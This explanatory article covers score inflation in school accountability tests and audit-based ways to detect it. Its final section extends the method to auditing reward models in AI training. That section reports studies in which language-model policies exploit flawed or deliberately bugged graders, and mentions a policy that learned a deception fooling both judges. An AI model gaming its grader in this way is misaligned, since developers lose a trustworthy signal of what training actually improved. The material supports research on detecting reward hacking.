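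They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken the TAAS. The table shows the correlations between several pairs of tests, first across pupils and then across school averages.

| Pair of tests | Correlation across pupils | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Science (multiple choice) and mathematics (open-ended) | 0.55 | 0.78 |
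| TAAS mathematics and mathematics (open-ended) | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and science (multiple choice) | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Pupils who did well on the TAAS tended to do well on the other tests too, but a school's average TAAS score was uncorrelated with its average on the other tests. Averaging over a school usually strengthens a correlation, because individual luck cancels out.

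Both could be true because scores varied much less across schools than across pupils. On TAAS mathematics, the standard deviation was 3.8 points across schools and 13.6 across pupils, so differences between schools accounted for roughly 8% of the variance. Those differences could be entirely misleading without much effect on the correlation across pupils. A developer who validated the test on individual pupils would have found moderate agreement and missed the problem. With only 20 schools, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.02 is wide, at about −0.43 to 0.46, but it lies below the interval around the correlation of 0.78. Klein and colleagues warn that the schools were not a representative sample, so the result may not hold elsewhere in Texas.

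In New York, gains on the state tests in the years before 2009 were about seven times as large as gains on NAEP in grade 8 and three times as large in grade 4. Such ratios need some care because they become very large when scores on the audit test hardly change. A state gain of 0.35 standard deviations and an audit gain of 0.05 give a ratio of seven, while gains of 0.60 and 0.30 give a ratio of two, but in both cases 0.30 standard deviations of the state gain did not appear on the audit test.

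### How typical were these cases?

Researchers chose several of these places because their gains looked suspicious, so their results probably overstate what happens in an ordinary state. The broadest recent estimate comes from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which compared changes in state test and NAEP scores across the country from 2009 to 2024, excluding periods in which a state changed its test or passing standards. On average, state scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores over two years. Earlier comparisons, covering 26 states in 2003–2005 and four states in the 1990s, found an average difference of about 0.08.

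The excess in Texas reading was larger, at about 0.09 per two years for white pupils and up to 0.17 for black and Hispanic pupils. An excess of 0.05 over two years is small, but it would reach 0.25 if it continued for a decade. Klein and colleagues cite a Tennessee study in which small classes raised third-grade reading scores by about that much. The excess may not accumulate at this rate, since theories of score inflation predict that it is greatest in a test's first years.

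*Two Watches* also shows how imprecise an audit can be. NAEP's two-year changes had a reliability of 0.49, so about half the variation between states in those changes came from sampling error. If a state's NAEP score rises by 0.10 more than the average state's, the best estimate of its true advantage is only about 0.05. State tests are more precise because they cover nearly every pupil, and Reardon and colleagues found that a statistical prediction from a state's own test scores could sometimes estimate the true NAEP change more accurately than the observed NAEP change did. An inflated measure can therefore still contain useful information about progress if researchers have an audit test to estimate the usual inflation and correct for it.

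### Test weights and inference weights

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, set out a theory of how inflation arises, which Koretz had developed with other colleagues. A test score depends on many elements of performance. Some are topics, such as geometry, and others are incidental, such as skill with multiple-choice questions. If π_i is a pupil's performance on element i and the score is ζ = f(π), the element's test weight is

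λ_i = ∂ζ/∂π_i

This is how much the score rises for a small improvement in that element alone. Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the conclusion people draw from the score. If the conclusion is that pupils are better at mathematics, geometry has a substantial inference weight and skill with multiple-choice questions has none. Koretz and Béguin say that inference weights are usually too vague to write down as numbers, but invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow.

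Suppose a mathematics curriculum has three topics with inference weights w_i. The state test omits one of them, statistics, so teachers move lesson time from statistics to the other two.

| Topic | Test weight | Inference weight | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.4 | +10 |
| Geometry | 0.4 | 0.3 | +5 |
| Statistics | 0 | 0.3 | −10 |

The test score rises by 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 points. Mathematics as the curriculum defines it improves by 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.3 × 10, or 2.5 points. The remaining 5.5 points are inflation, which in a simple weighted sum like this equals

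Σ (λ_i − w_i) · Δπ_i

Scores therefore become inflated only when the test weights topics differently from the subject as a whole and performance changes unevenly across those topics. If all three topics had improved by 10 points, the test score and mathematics as a whole would both have risen by 10, even though the test omits statistics. When nobody is teaching to the test, pupils who are good at arithmetic are usually good at statistics too, so a test without statistics can still rank pupils well. Teachers weaken that relationship when they shift their effort towards the tested topics.

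This shift is called reallocation. The pupils in the example are better at arithmetic, so a report on arithmetic alone would be accurate. The error comes from treating a total score that comes mostly from arithmetic and geometry as a measure of all mathematics.

Coaching means preparing for details of a test that do not matter to the conclusion drawn from its scores. Koretz and Béguin take an example from a preparation book for the tenth-grade test in Massachusetts. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sides of a right-angled triangle satisfy a² + b² = c², where c is the longest side. Test writers usually choose triangles with whole-number sides, so the book tells pupils to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who sees shorter sides of 6 and 8 can double 3:4:5 and answer 10 without knowing the theorem. If the shorter sides are 4 and 6, the answer is √52, or about 7.2,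 and the memorized ratios don't help. Recognizing these ratios has a positive test weight and an inference weight of zero.

Unlike reallocation, coaching also makes results for individual topics misleading. If coaching raises success on whole-number triangles from 40% to 80% but leaves success on other triangles at 40%, even a report on Pythagoras' theorem alone will be wrong.

Scoring guides create similar opportunities. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher's remark that "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

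*Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that score inflation needs more than the popular remedy of aligning the test closely with the official curriculum. A test can include a question on every part of the curriculum and still leave most of it untested, because each part allows many different questions. For example, the curriculum expects students to apply Pythagoras' theorem to triangles that the test never uses.

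The theory also implies that an audit test can detect inflation only where its weights differ from those of the high-stakes test and are closer to the inference weights. If the audit covered arithmetic and geometry equally but omitted statistics, scores on it would rise by 7.5 points and seem to confirm almost the whole 8-point gain. Liu and colleagues' reference judge failed in a similar way, because the policy had learned a deception that worked on both judges.

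### Why reliable tests are easy to coach for

In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, the economist Derek Neal (2013) argues that test developers create many of these opportunities themselves, for good technical reasons. If this year's questions are all new and scores go up, this year's pupils may know more than last year's, or the questions may be easier. To tell which, developers repeat some questions, or try out questions on pupils in advance to measure their difficulty. In many testing systems, a fifth or more of the questions come from the previous year's test, and developers are advised to make the repeated questions a miniature version of the whole test. A teacher with a copy of last year's test therefore has an excellent guide to this year's.

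The statistical models behind modern tests also make the questions more uniform. They assume that a stronger pupil always has a better chance than a weaker one on every question, and that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Developers discard questions that violate these assumptions in trials, and they have good reason to reuse formats that pass. Their written specifications for future questions add to the uniformity, and Neal doubts that anyone can keep the specifications secret when a lot depends on the results.

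Neal's main illustration is the American licensing exam for accountants. The pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while the format and content stayed about the same. In 2011 the examiners changed the computer format but made no significant change to the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth in one year. The examiners maintain that the passing standard is constant, so a higher pass rate should mean better-prepared candidates. Neal attributes this pattern to preparation companies, which had gradually worked out how to coach for the old format and had to start again with the new one. Other causes may have contributed. The examiners had announced the changes more than a year in advance, so well-prepared candidates may have hurried to take the old version.

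Coaching of this kind may do little harm when a test is used for selection. If every candidate for an accounting exam takes a preparation course, and the better accountants benefit at least as much as the others, the exam will still rank them correctly. Accountability systems, however, use scores as an incentive meant to improve everyday teaching, so time spent on coaching is a direct loss.

Neal proposes using two separate tests. A conventional low-stakes test would track achievement over time, while a second test, with no repeated questions and unpredictable formats, would be used only to rank schools or teachers. The second test could not show whether this year's pupils know more than last year's, but ranking does not require that. Koretz and Béguin prefer to keep one test and include audit questions in it.

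### Cheating as a rival explanation

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, blames score inflation on cheating and poor test security, whether the stakes are high or low. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) revisits the scandal that first drew attention to inflated scores. In 1987 the physician John Cannell reported that every American state was above the national average on elementary school tests. Journalists called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Phelps points out that almost none of these tests had official consequences for anyone. Schools often gave the tests themselves, without outside supervision, and could use the same questions for years.

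In *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, Phelps (2017) adds that university admission tests and licensing examinations have high stakes and strict security, and show no score inflation. Neal's accountancy examination may be a counterexample, because it is a licensing examination and coaching would explain the rise and fall in its pass rate.

Phelps's reanalysis of Cannell's data does not settle the matter. His rough measure of inflation was how far a state's results exceeded the national average, adjusted for its performance on NAEP. Inflation was 8.9 percentage points in states with tight security and 10.6 in states with lax security, but only six states had tight security. It was 11.4 points in states with a high-stakes test and 8.2 in states without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. This second comparison grouped states by whether they had a high-stakes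 test anywhere in their system, not by whether the inflated scores themselves had consequences.

Manipulation happens with and without high stakes. IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* describes an experiment in Chicago in which researchers suspected some teachers of cheating and retested their classes under controlled conditions. The scores of those classes fell sharply. In Italy, where local teachers supervise and mark the national test, primary pupils in the poorer south outscored those in the north, although international tests show the reverse. An audit test cannot separate cheating from coaching or reallocation, because all three raise the high-stakes score without raising the audit score as much.

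But cheating is unlikely to explain the 1991 results. A few weeks after the district's own testing, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with the same format and content but different questions. If teachers had leaked the questions or corrected the answer sheets, pupils should have scored lower on this form. In all three subjects, the median stayed within two percentile points and one month of the district's result. Practice from the first sitting could have hidden a small drop, but probably not one large enough to explain the half-year gap in mathematics.

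Pupils did about as well on the parallel form, which had no consequences for them, as on the real test. That result also answers Phelps's objection that low-stakes tests are useless for auditing because pupils do not try. Koretz and Béguin still count motivation among the weaknesses of separate audit tests, since pupils' effort could change over time. Phelps fairly criticizes the researchers for never identifying the district or its tests, which means nobody can repeat the study. This criticism does not apply to the comparisons with NAEP in Texas, which used public data.

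Phelps also argues that coaching hardly works. He cites a review of 21 studies of coaching for the SAT, the American university admission test. Coaching raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics, effects he calls "virtually nothing". But white fourth-graders in Texas gained only 0.13 standard deviations in reading on NAEP in four years, so a coaching effect of 0.16 could be mistaken for several years of real progress. The SAT studies also looked at short courses, whereas a school can prepare its pupils throughout the year.

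### What counts as confirmation?

Some serious researchers defended the Texas gains. Earlier in 2000, another RAND team, led by David Grissmer, had found that Texas pupils scored higher on NAEP than similar pupils in other states. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the seeming contradiction between the two reports. The second report appeared two weeks before the presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate.

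The findings are compatible, because a state can have relatively high scores, and can even be improving, while its own test exaggerates the improvement. Klein and colleagues agreed that fourth-grade mathematics had improved much more in Texas than nationally, but they found nothing unusual in how much pupils progressed after fourth grade. Between fourth grade in 1992 and eighth grade in 1996, white pupils' average NAEP mathematics score rose by 56 points in Texas and 54 nationally, and black pupils' average rose by 50 points in both. Texas officials also gave some pupils a national commercial test, and those pupils scored slightly above average. But the participating schools chose which classes took it, and the results came from a single year, so they could not show whether pupils had improved.

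Another defence is that the TAAS tested the Texas curriculum and NAEP did not, so pupils might have made real progress on material that NAEP covers only lightly. For this reason, Neal accepts that diverging trends are not definitive proof of inflation, although he finds many of the results hard to explain otherwise. Klein and colleagues doubted that reading and mathematics could be so different in Texas from the rest of the country. But they had not compared the content of the two tests in detail, so they could not say how much of the gap came from differences in coverage.

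The audit test can also have errors. NAEP allows schools to exclude some pupils with disabilities, so a state may appear to improve if it excludes more of them than before. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that exclusions rose in Texas while falling nationally, which would mean that even the modest NAEP gains were too high. Kentucky's reading gain on NAEP between 1994 and 1998 raised a similar concern. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

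In 2002 a panel of the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees NAEP, advised against using NAEP as a strict test of the validity of state results. It concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test. By this rule, NAEP confirmed the reading gains in Texas, although the gains on the TAAS were more than twice as large. The rule tests only whether pupils improved, so it cannot detect inflation that exaggerates a real gain. But requiring equal gains would also cause mistakes, because NAEP's two-year changes are so noisy that many states with genuine progress would fail.

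## Can audit questions be built into the test itself?

Separate audit tests exposed large differences between reported and real progress, but school systems can seldom rely on them. Koretz and Béguin list the practical obstacles. NAEP covers only three grades and does not run every year. An available audit test may differ from the high-stakes test in content, scale, pupils' effort and which pupils schools exclude. If only a sample of schools takes the audit, the sample may change from year to year, by accident or on purpose. Commissioning a new audit test would solve only some of these problems.

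Their alternative is the self-monitoring assessment, a high-stakes test that mixes audit questions with ordinary ones. The same pupils answer both kinds on the same day, with the same reasons to try. If pupils have mainly learned to answer familiar questions, they should do worse on the audit questions than the questions' difficulty would explain.

Such a test could also show which schools have inflated scores, which NAEP cannot do. This was one purpose of a federal research grant of about $1.6 million to Koretz, which ran from 2011 to 2016, according to the US Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*.

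### Content audits and style audits

Koretz and Béguin distinguish two kinds of audit question. A content audit question covers material that the ordinary questions leave out but that matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. If the state test never includes statistics, a statistics question can show whether teachers have stopped teaching it. A style audit question covers the same material as an ordinary question but changes an incidental feature. If every line graphed on past tests sloped upwards, an audit question might use one that slopes downwards.

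Content audits are aimed at reallocation and style audits at coaching. Changes in style can measurably affect how hard a question is. Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004), cited by Koretz and Béguin, studied mathematics questions for the GRE, an American graduate admission test, and found that questions sharing both content and style with an earlier question were generally easier than those sharing only its content.

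Designers have to decide what the score is supposed to mean before they write audit questions. Koretz and Béguin criticize the 2002 NAEP panel for treating differences in format as a benign reason why gains on a state test might not appear on NAEP. If the conclusion drawn from the score isn't supposed to depend on format, a gain that disappears when the format changes is inflation.

Designers then look for patterns in past tests and scoring guides that teachers could exploit. Test-preparation books show which patterns teachers are likely to know about. Repeated patterns are fairly easy to find by comparing several years' tests side by side, but small omissions are harder to find because the designer has to keep in mind everything the test could have asked.

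### When the audit questions enter

Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in when pupils first see the audit questions.

| When audit questions enter | Common scale with the ordinary questions? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First year, same questions every year | Yes | Designers must guess what teachers will coach, and teachers may anticipate the audit |
| First year, in several sets that later alternate | Yes | Designers must still guess, though they can cover more possibilities |
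| After two or more years | No | Nobody can directly measure the inflation that has already built up |
| Some in the first year, more later | Yes, if the original audit questions remain uncoached | The audit takes up more of the test |
| Later, with pupils elsewhere also answering both kinds | Yes, if the relative difficulty is the same for those pupils | Cost, cooperation and motivation |

Audit questions that are present from the start provide a baseline from before anyone has had time to coach. Test developers usually describe each question with a formula such as

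P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the pupil's ability, β the question's difficulty, α how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker pupils, and γ the chance of guessing correctly. In the first year, developers estimate these values for ordinary and audit questions together, which puts both sets on one scale. A year later, they can check whether the repeated ordinary questions have become easier relative to the audit questions. If pupils have simply learned more mathematics, a higher θ should explain the improvement on both sets.

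However, developers have to write audit questions before they know what teachers will do. If they audit geometry while schools are neglecting statistics, they may wrongly conclude that scores are not inflated. Teachers may also study the audit questions, just as a model in training may learn to satisfy an audit that affects its reward. Giving the questions to only a sample of pupils in the first year would reduce this risk. Koretz and Béguin think the design is most useful when developers already know what a test will neglect, for example because they decided to give part of the curriculum little weight.

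Developers who wait a few years can aim audit questions at the preparation schools actually use, but by then the difficulty of the ordinary questions may no longer be trustworthy.

### The identification problem

Suppose 50% of pupils answer a typical ordinary question correctly in the first year, and 65% do in the third. In the third year, the developers add audit questions, and 50% of pupils answer a typical one correctly. The third-year gap of 15 percentage points between ordinary and audit questions could be 10 points of inflation and 5 points because the audit questions are harder. It could also be all inflation or all difficulty. The results fit each of these explanations because no pupil answered the audit questions before the coaching began. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because more than one set of values for the unknown quantities produces the same data. Testing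 more pupils would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show how to divide it.

If the test had included the audit questions in the first year, we could separate inflation from difficulty. Suppose that 45% of pupils had got a typical audit question right that year. The initial gap of 5 points would be the difference in difficulty, and the other 10 points would be inflation.

The usual method of comparing tests from different years cannot supply the missing baseline. It relies on repeated questions, called linking questions, and assumes that each stays equally difficult for pupils of the same ability. Coaching makes linking questions easier without a matching rise in ability, so the method overestimates pupils' ability. When those pupils then do poorly on the audit questions, the method overestimates how hard those questions are, which hides the inflation. Audit questions added late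 can still detect inflation that arises afterwards, because the gap will widen. But they may miss inflation from the first few years, when Koretz and Béguin say large inflation often occurs.

Pupils in another state or district who had not prepared for the high-stakes test could provide the baseline by answering both kinds of question, which would show how hard each kind is without coaching. However, their schools have little to gain from extra testing, and their curriculum may favour one kind of question. They may also make less effort on questions that look hard. Koretz and Béguin recall a high-school trial in which most pupils left the difficult written questions blank. If outside pupils skip audit questions, those questions will seem harder than they are, and the audit will underestimate inflation.

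### Comparing groups of schools

Part of the problem goes away if the aim is to find where inflation is worst rather than to measure its total. Suppose schools under strong pressure and other schools take the same test.

| Schools | Ordinary questions correct | Audit questions correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under strong pressure | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Others | 58% | 48% | 10 points |

The difference in difficulty is unknown, but if it is the same for both groups, subtracting one gap from the other removes it. Inflation is then 10 points higher in the schools under strong pressure. It might be 15 points in those schools and 5 in the others, or 10 and 0, and the comparison can't show which. If inflation were 15 points in every school, the comparison would not reveal it.

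Koretz and Barron tried a version of this in their 1998 study of Kentucky, using questions from the state test. They asked whether new questions were harder, relative to reused ones, in schools with unusually large gains. They found no relationship in reading and a modest one in three of four comparisons in mathematics. Koretz and Béguin think purpose-built audit questions would have shown a stronger relationship, since Kentucky's new questions resembled the old ones and coaching probably helped with both.

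### The New York trials

The first trials of purpose-built audit questions used New York's mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8. New York law required the state to publish all its test questions, which, according to Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards*, made it easier for teachers to prepare pupils for the test. The state was a convenient place for the trials because the earlier comparison with NAEP had already shown severe inflation there. In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) therefore tested whether audit questions could detect the inflation at all, rather than trying to measure it.

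The researchers used four kinds of audit question:

- **Material outside the state's standards.** The standards set out what pupils should learn. These questions covered important topics from NAEP or the Massachusetts curriculum that New York had left out.
- **Standards never tested.** New York expected schools to teach this material, but it had not appeared on earlier tests.
- **Broader versions of a standard.** New York wrote some standards so narrowly that they almost implied a particular question. These audit questions went slightly beyond the wording while testing the same idea.
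- **Broader versions of a question.** A standard might cover several ways of moving a shape on a grid, while past tests asked only about rotation. The audit question would use one of the other movements, or present familiar material differently.

Most of the audit questions the researchers supplied came from existing tests, including NAEP and the Massachusetts and Pennsylvania state tests. For the last two kinds, they changed as little as possible, so that a poor result would not simply reflect a harder question. They acknowledge that this may have made some audit questions too similar to the ordinary ones.

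| Trial | Where the audit questions appeared | Audit questions per pupil | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field test | A separate test for trying out new questions | 6 | Few pupils, who may not have tried hard |
| Embedded questions | The real state test | Up to 4 | Very few audit questions |
| Newly tested standards | The real state test in 2011 | More than in the other trials | The researchers did not choose the questions |

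The third trial was unplanned. New York lengthened its tests in 2011 in response to concerns about score inflation, and added questions on standards it had never tested before. Koretz and colleagues used the new questions as the audit, with samples of nearly 200,000 pupils in each grade.

None of the trials had a baseline from before coaching began, so the researchers compared groups. They subtracted each pupil's share of correct answers on the audit questions from the share on the ordinary questions, and checked whether this gap was larger where earlier research had found more test preparation. Their most important group was "bubble" pupils, who had scored up to three points below the passing mark the year before. Schools judged by their pass rates have a strong reason to focus on these pupils.

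The results were clearest in fourth grade. In all seven versions of the test that the researchers considered reliable enough to analyse, the gap was significantly larger for bubble pupils than for others. Poverty had a weaker and less consistent effect, about a third as large as that of bubble status in the 2011 trial. Questions on material outside the state's standards generally produced the weakest results, perhaps because no New York school had to teach that material, so coached and uncoached pupils were equally unprepared for it.

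Questions on the newly tested standards worked as an audit in two of the three grades. In the third, pupils did almost as well on the audit questions as on the others, and the two scores were strongly correlated. Success rates had fallen throughout the ordinary questions that year, which suggested to Koretz and colleagues that the state had made the whole test less predictable. If so, the audit questions no longer differed enough from the rest to work as an audit.

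Several of the eighth-grade audit questions also performed so poorly in the field test that the researchers replaced them, and most seventh-grade versions showed almost no gap. The trials are fair evidence that built-in audits can detect inflation, but an audit that finds none is therefore weak evidence that a test is sound.

### Could difficulty explain the gap?

The comparison assumes that, without coaching, the difference in difficulty would be the same for every group. Koretz and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the changes they made were incidental and should not affect one group more than another. But they measured the gap in percentages of correct answers, and on that scale, making a question harder does not lower every pupil's score by the same number of points.

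The formula for P(correct) shows this. With α = 1 and γ = 0, a pupil of average ability (θ = 0) has a 73% chance of correctly answering an ordinary question of difficulty −1 and a 50% chance on an audit question of difficulty 0, a gap of 23 points. A strong pupil (θ = 2) has chances of 95% and 88%, a gap of 7 points. The gap is also 7 points for very weak pupils (θ = −3), because both questions are much too hard for them.

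Bubble pupils may therefore show a larger gap than strong pupils even if nobody has coached them. The clearest results came from fourth grade, which was also the grade where the audit questions were consistently harder. The main analysis controlled for race, poverty and bubble status, but had no separate measure of earlier achievement. Difficulty could thus explain part of the bubble result, though Koretz and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the audit is working when audit questions are harder than the ordinary ones they closely match. Comparing bubble pupils with pupils just above the passing mark would be more convincing, because the two groups have similar ability but schools have less reason to coach pupils above the mark.

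### Why the difference between two scores is unreliable

A further obstacle is statistical. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that is not random error. If two scores have equal variances, reliabilities r₁₁ and r₂₂, and a correlation of r₁₂, the reliability of the difference between them is

(r₁₁ + r₂₂ − 2r₁₂) / (2 − 2r₁₂)

If the two scores have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a correlation of 0.75, the reliability of their difference is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Four fifths of the variance in the difference is therefore error, even though each score is respectably reliable. Subtraction removes most of what the scores have in common, which is mainly the pupil's mathematical ability, but the errors are independent, so their variances add.

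The New York audits had shorter sections and even lower reliabilities, with most estimates for individual pupils between −0.04 and 0.11. A true reliability cannot be negative, but sampling error can push an estimate below zero when the true value is tiny. Koretz and colleagues set negative estimates to zero and based their main results only on versions of the test with an estimated reliability of at least 0.05.

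They blame the small number of audit questions more than their quality, and longer audits would help. But the difference between the ordinary and audit scores gains reliability more slowly than the audit score does. Suppose that pupils' true scores on the two sections have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9. If the ordinary section has a reliability of 0.9 and the short audit section 0.4, the difference has a reliability of 0.11. With four times as many audit questions, the audit section's reliability rises to 0.73, but the difference's reliability rises only to 0.29.

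The reliability of the difference measures only how well the audit can distinguish one pupil's inflation from another's, so it can be low even when inflation is large. If coaching raised every pupil's score by 10 points, inflation would not vary between pupils, and the difference could have a reliability of zero.

### What averaging over schools can recover

Averaging over a school's pupils removes much of the random error. Suppose that the gap has a reliability of 0.10 for individual pupils, and half of the real variation is between schools. If the total variance is 1, schools differ with a variance of 0.05, and the other 0.95 comes from differences and errors within schools. In a school with n pupils, the average gap has a reliability of

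0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/n)

The reliability of a school's average is 0.34 with 10 pupils and 0.72 with 50, so a measure that is useless for one pupil can be informative about a school. The result depends on how much schools really differ. If only a tenth of the real variation were between schools, the average for 50 pupils would have a reliability of 0.34.

The fourth-grade results are consistent with this. In the two trials on the real state test, schools with more bubble pupils had larger average gaps, and the relationship was significant in three of four analyses. In the field test, which had few pupils, the school results were inconsistent.

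Testing more pupils, however, does not make up for having too few audit questions. In the trial with embedded questions, all pupils in a school took the same version of the test, which had at most four audit questions. A school that happened to have taught two of those topics thoroughly would look free of inflation, however many of its pupils took the test. Giving different audit questions to different pupils in the same school would reduce this error. Averaging across pupils also does not solve the identification problem, because the unknown difference in difficulty is part of every school's average.

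### Obstacles to adoption

Neal's proposed second test would discourage coaching by being unpredictable throughout. Koretz and Béguin consider a wholly unpredictable test impractical, partly because developers would have to write far more questions. A small audit section requires less new material and may still discourage coaching, since teachers know it could reveal the practice.

The people who would have to approve audit questions have little reason to want them. Teachers, schools and state officials all benefit from rising scores, and an audit can only reduce the reported gains or leave them unchanged. Koretz and Béguin conclude that either the policy must change or an independent body with no stake in the gains must take part. In a 2020 blog post quoted by Nonpartisan Education Review, Koretz wrote that the few proposals to redesign tests to resist score inflation, including this one,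 have prompted little further research and "have not affected practice".

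## How can an audit test be run on a reward model during training?

Unlike a school system, a developer can test a policy on thousands of audit prompts at every stage of training, and can test a saved copy of the starting policy on questions written later. Several recent studies compare training gains with gains on a second measure, much as the school audits did.

### From schools to graders

In the school method, the developer first states what the score is supposed to mean. For a grader of medical answers, the target might be advice that is correct, relevant and complete enough to act on. The developer then studies the grading instructions and preference data, in place of past tests, and lists what the grader rewards, what it leaves out and which incidental patterns recur. For example, the grader might give credit for mentioning side effects but not check the dosage. The highest-scoring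 outputs from early training show which patterns the policy has already picked up, just as test-preparation books show which patterns teachers have picked up.

The next step is to choose an audit measure that covers the target and is not used in training. Here it could be a pharmacist's check of the dosage in a sample of answers, or a panel of stronger judges. The audit also should not be used to choose which version of the policy to release. If the developer saves twenty versions during training and releases the one with the highest audit score, the audit becomes a weak optimization target, and that version's score will be somewhat too high.

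The developer then optimizes at several strengths, either by increasing n in best-of-n sampling or by saving the policy at regular intervals during reinforcement learning. They compare the gains on the two measures.

### An index of how much carries over

A simple index modelled on the school audits summarizes the comparison. The index is new, so it has no accepted thresholds.

carry-over index = 1 − (audit gain / training gain)

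Each gain is the change in the average score on that measure, divided by the standard deviation of the starting policy's scores on it. If the training score rises by 1.0 standard deviations and the audit score by 0.3, the index is 0.7, so 70% of the training gain did not carry over to the audit score. An index of 0 means the whole gain carried over, 1 means none did, and a value above 1 means the audit score fell. The index is unstable when the training gain is small, so a developer should report both gains with it.

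Even a grader with no exploitable flaw will usually have an index above zero. In the earlier model with only normal noise, the audit gain is r times the training gain, where r is the correlation between the two scores, so the index is 1 − r at every n. At 75% pairwise agreement, the index is about 0.3. The agreement score predicts this part of the index. Exploitation makes the index rise as optimization gets stronger, as the last two columns below illustrate with invented audit gains.

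| n | Training gain | Audit gain, normal noise only | Index | Audit gain, exploitable grader | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The index requires both gains to be on a comparable scale. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of its scores, as in the school audits, achieves this, but random error distorts the result. Suppose a policy's true quality improves by one standard deviation and both measures capture the full improvement, but the training score has a reliability of 0.9 and the audit score only 0.5. Error widens the spread of the audit scores more, so the gain appears as 0.95 (√0.9) on the training score and 0.71 (√0.5) on the audit score. The index is then 0.25 even without any reward hacking. Averaging several audit judgments of each output reduces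 this bias. A ceiling on the training score makes the index too low by limiting the training gain.

### Why the audit needs a control run

A low audit gain can also mean that the audit responds weakly to real improvement, or that training changed something unrelated to the grader's flaws. A control run repeats the training with the same policy, prompts and settings, but with a grader that lacks the suspected flaw. If the main run has an index of 0.7 and the control run gains 1.0 on its grader and 0.4 on the audit, the control's index is 0.6, and most of the main run's shortfall has little to do with the flaw. If the control run instead gains 1.0 and 0.9, the flaw is the most likely cause.

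Developers seldom have a flawless grader to use as the control, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used an ordinary language-model judge and planted a known flaw in a copy. A second judge looked for a feature such as self-praise and added 0.5 to the reward of any answer that had it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO under four such flaws on each of two datasets, and recorded the reward with and without the bonus.

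The table shows the results for the medical dataset. HealthBench tests medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians, and WritingBench tests writing.

| Policy | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 4.5 |
| Trained without a planted flaw | 47.4 | 4.1 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 4.0 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 3.3 |

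The policy trained with a bonus for certain words gained 1.6 points on HealthBench, while the control, trained without that bonus, gained 4.6. The planted flaw therefore eliminated about two thirds of the available improvement. Without the control, the 1.6-point gain would look like a modest success. On WritingBench, the same policy lost 0.5 points and the control lost 0.4, so the flaw explains very little of the decline.

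The policies exploited the planted flaw in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. An audit at a single early checkpoint would have missed some of these cases. Wang and colleagues know roughly when the exploitation began, so other researchers can use their set-up to test whether an audit detects it in time.

### Separating the grader's errors from the rubric's omissions

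Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller audit of rubric-based graders in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each prompt had its own list of weighted criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms". A language-model judge, which they call a verifier, decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b.

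Their audit measure was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different companies. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between its scores and the training scores came from the judges' verdicts. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check, and calculated

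exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the verifier newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 78 of them, the rate is 39%. The table shows this rate alongside the verifiers' agreement with the panel on the starting policy's answers.

| Verifier and field | Agreement before training | Judgments that wrongly gave credit before training | Exploitation rate during training |
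|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

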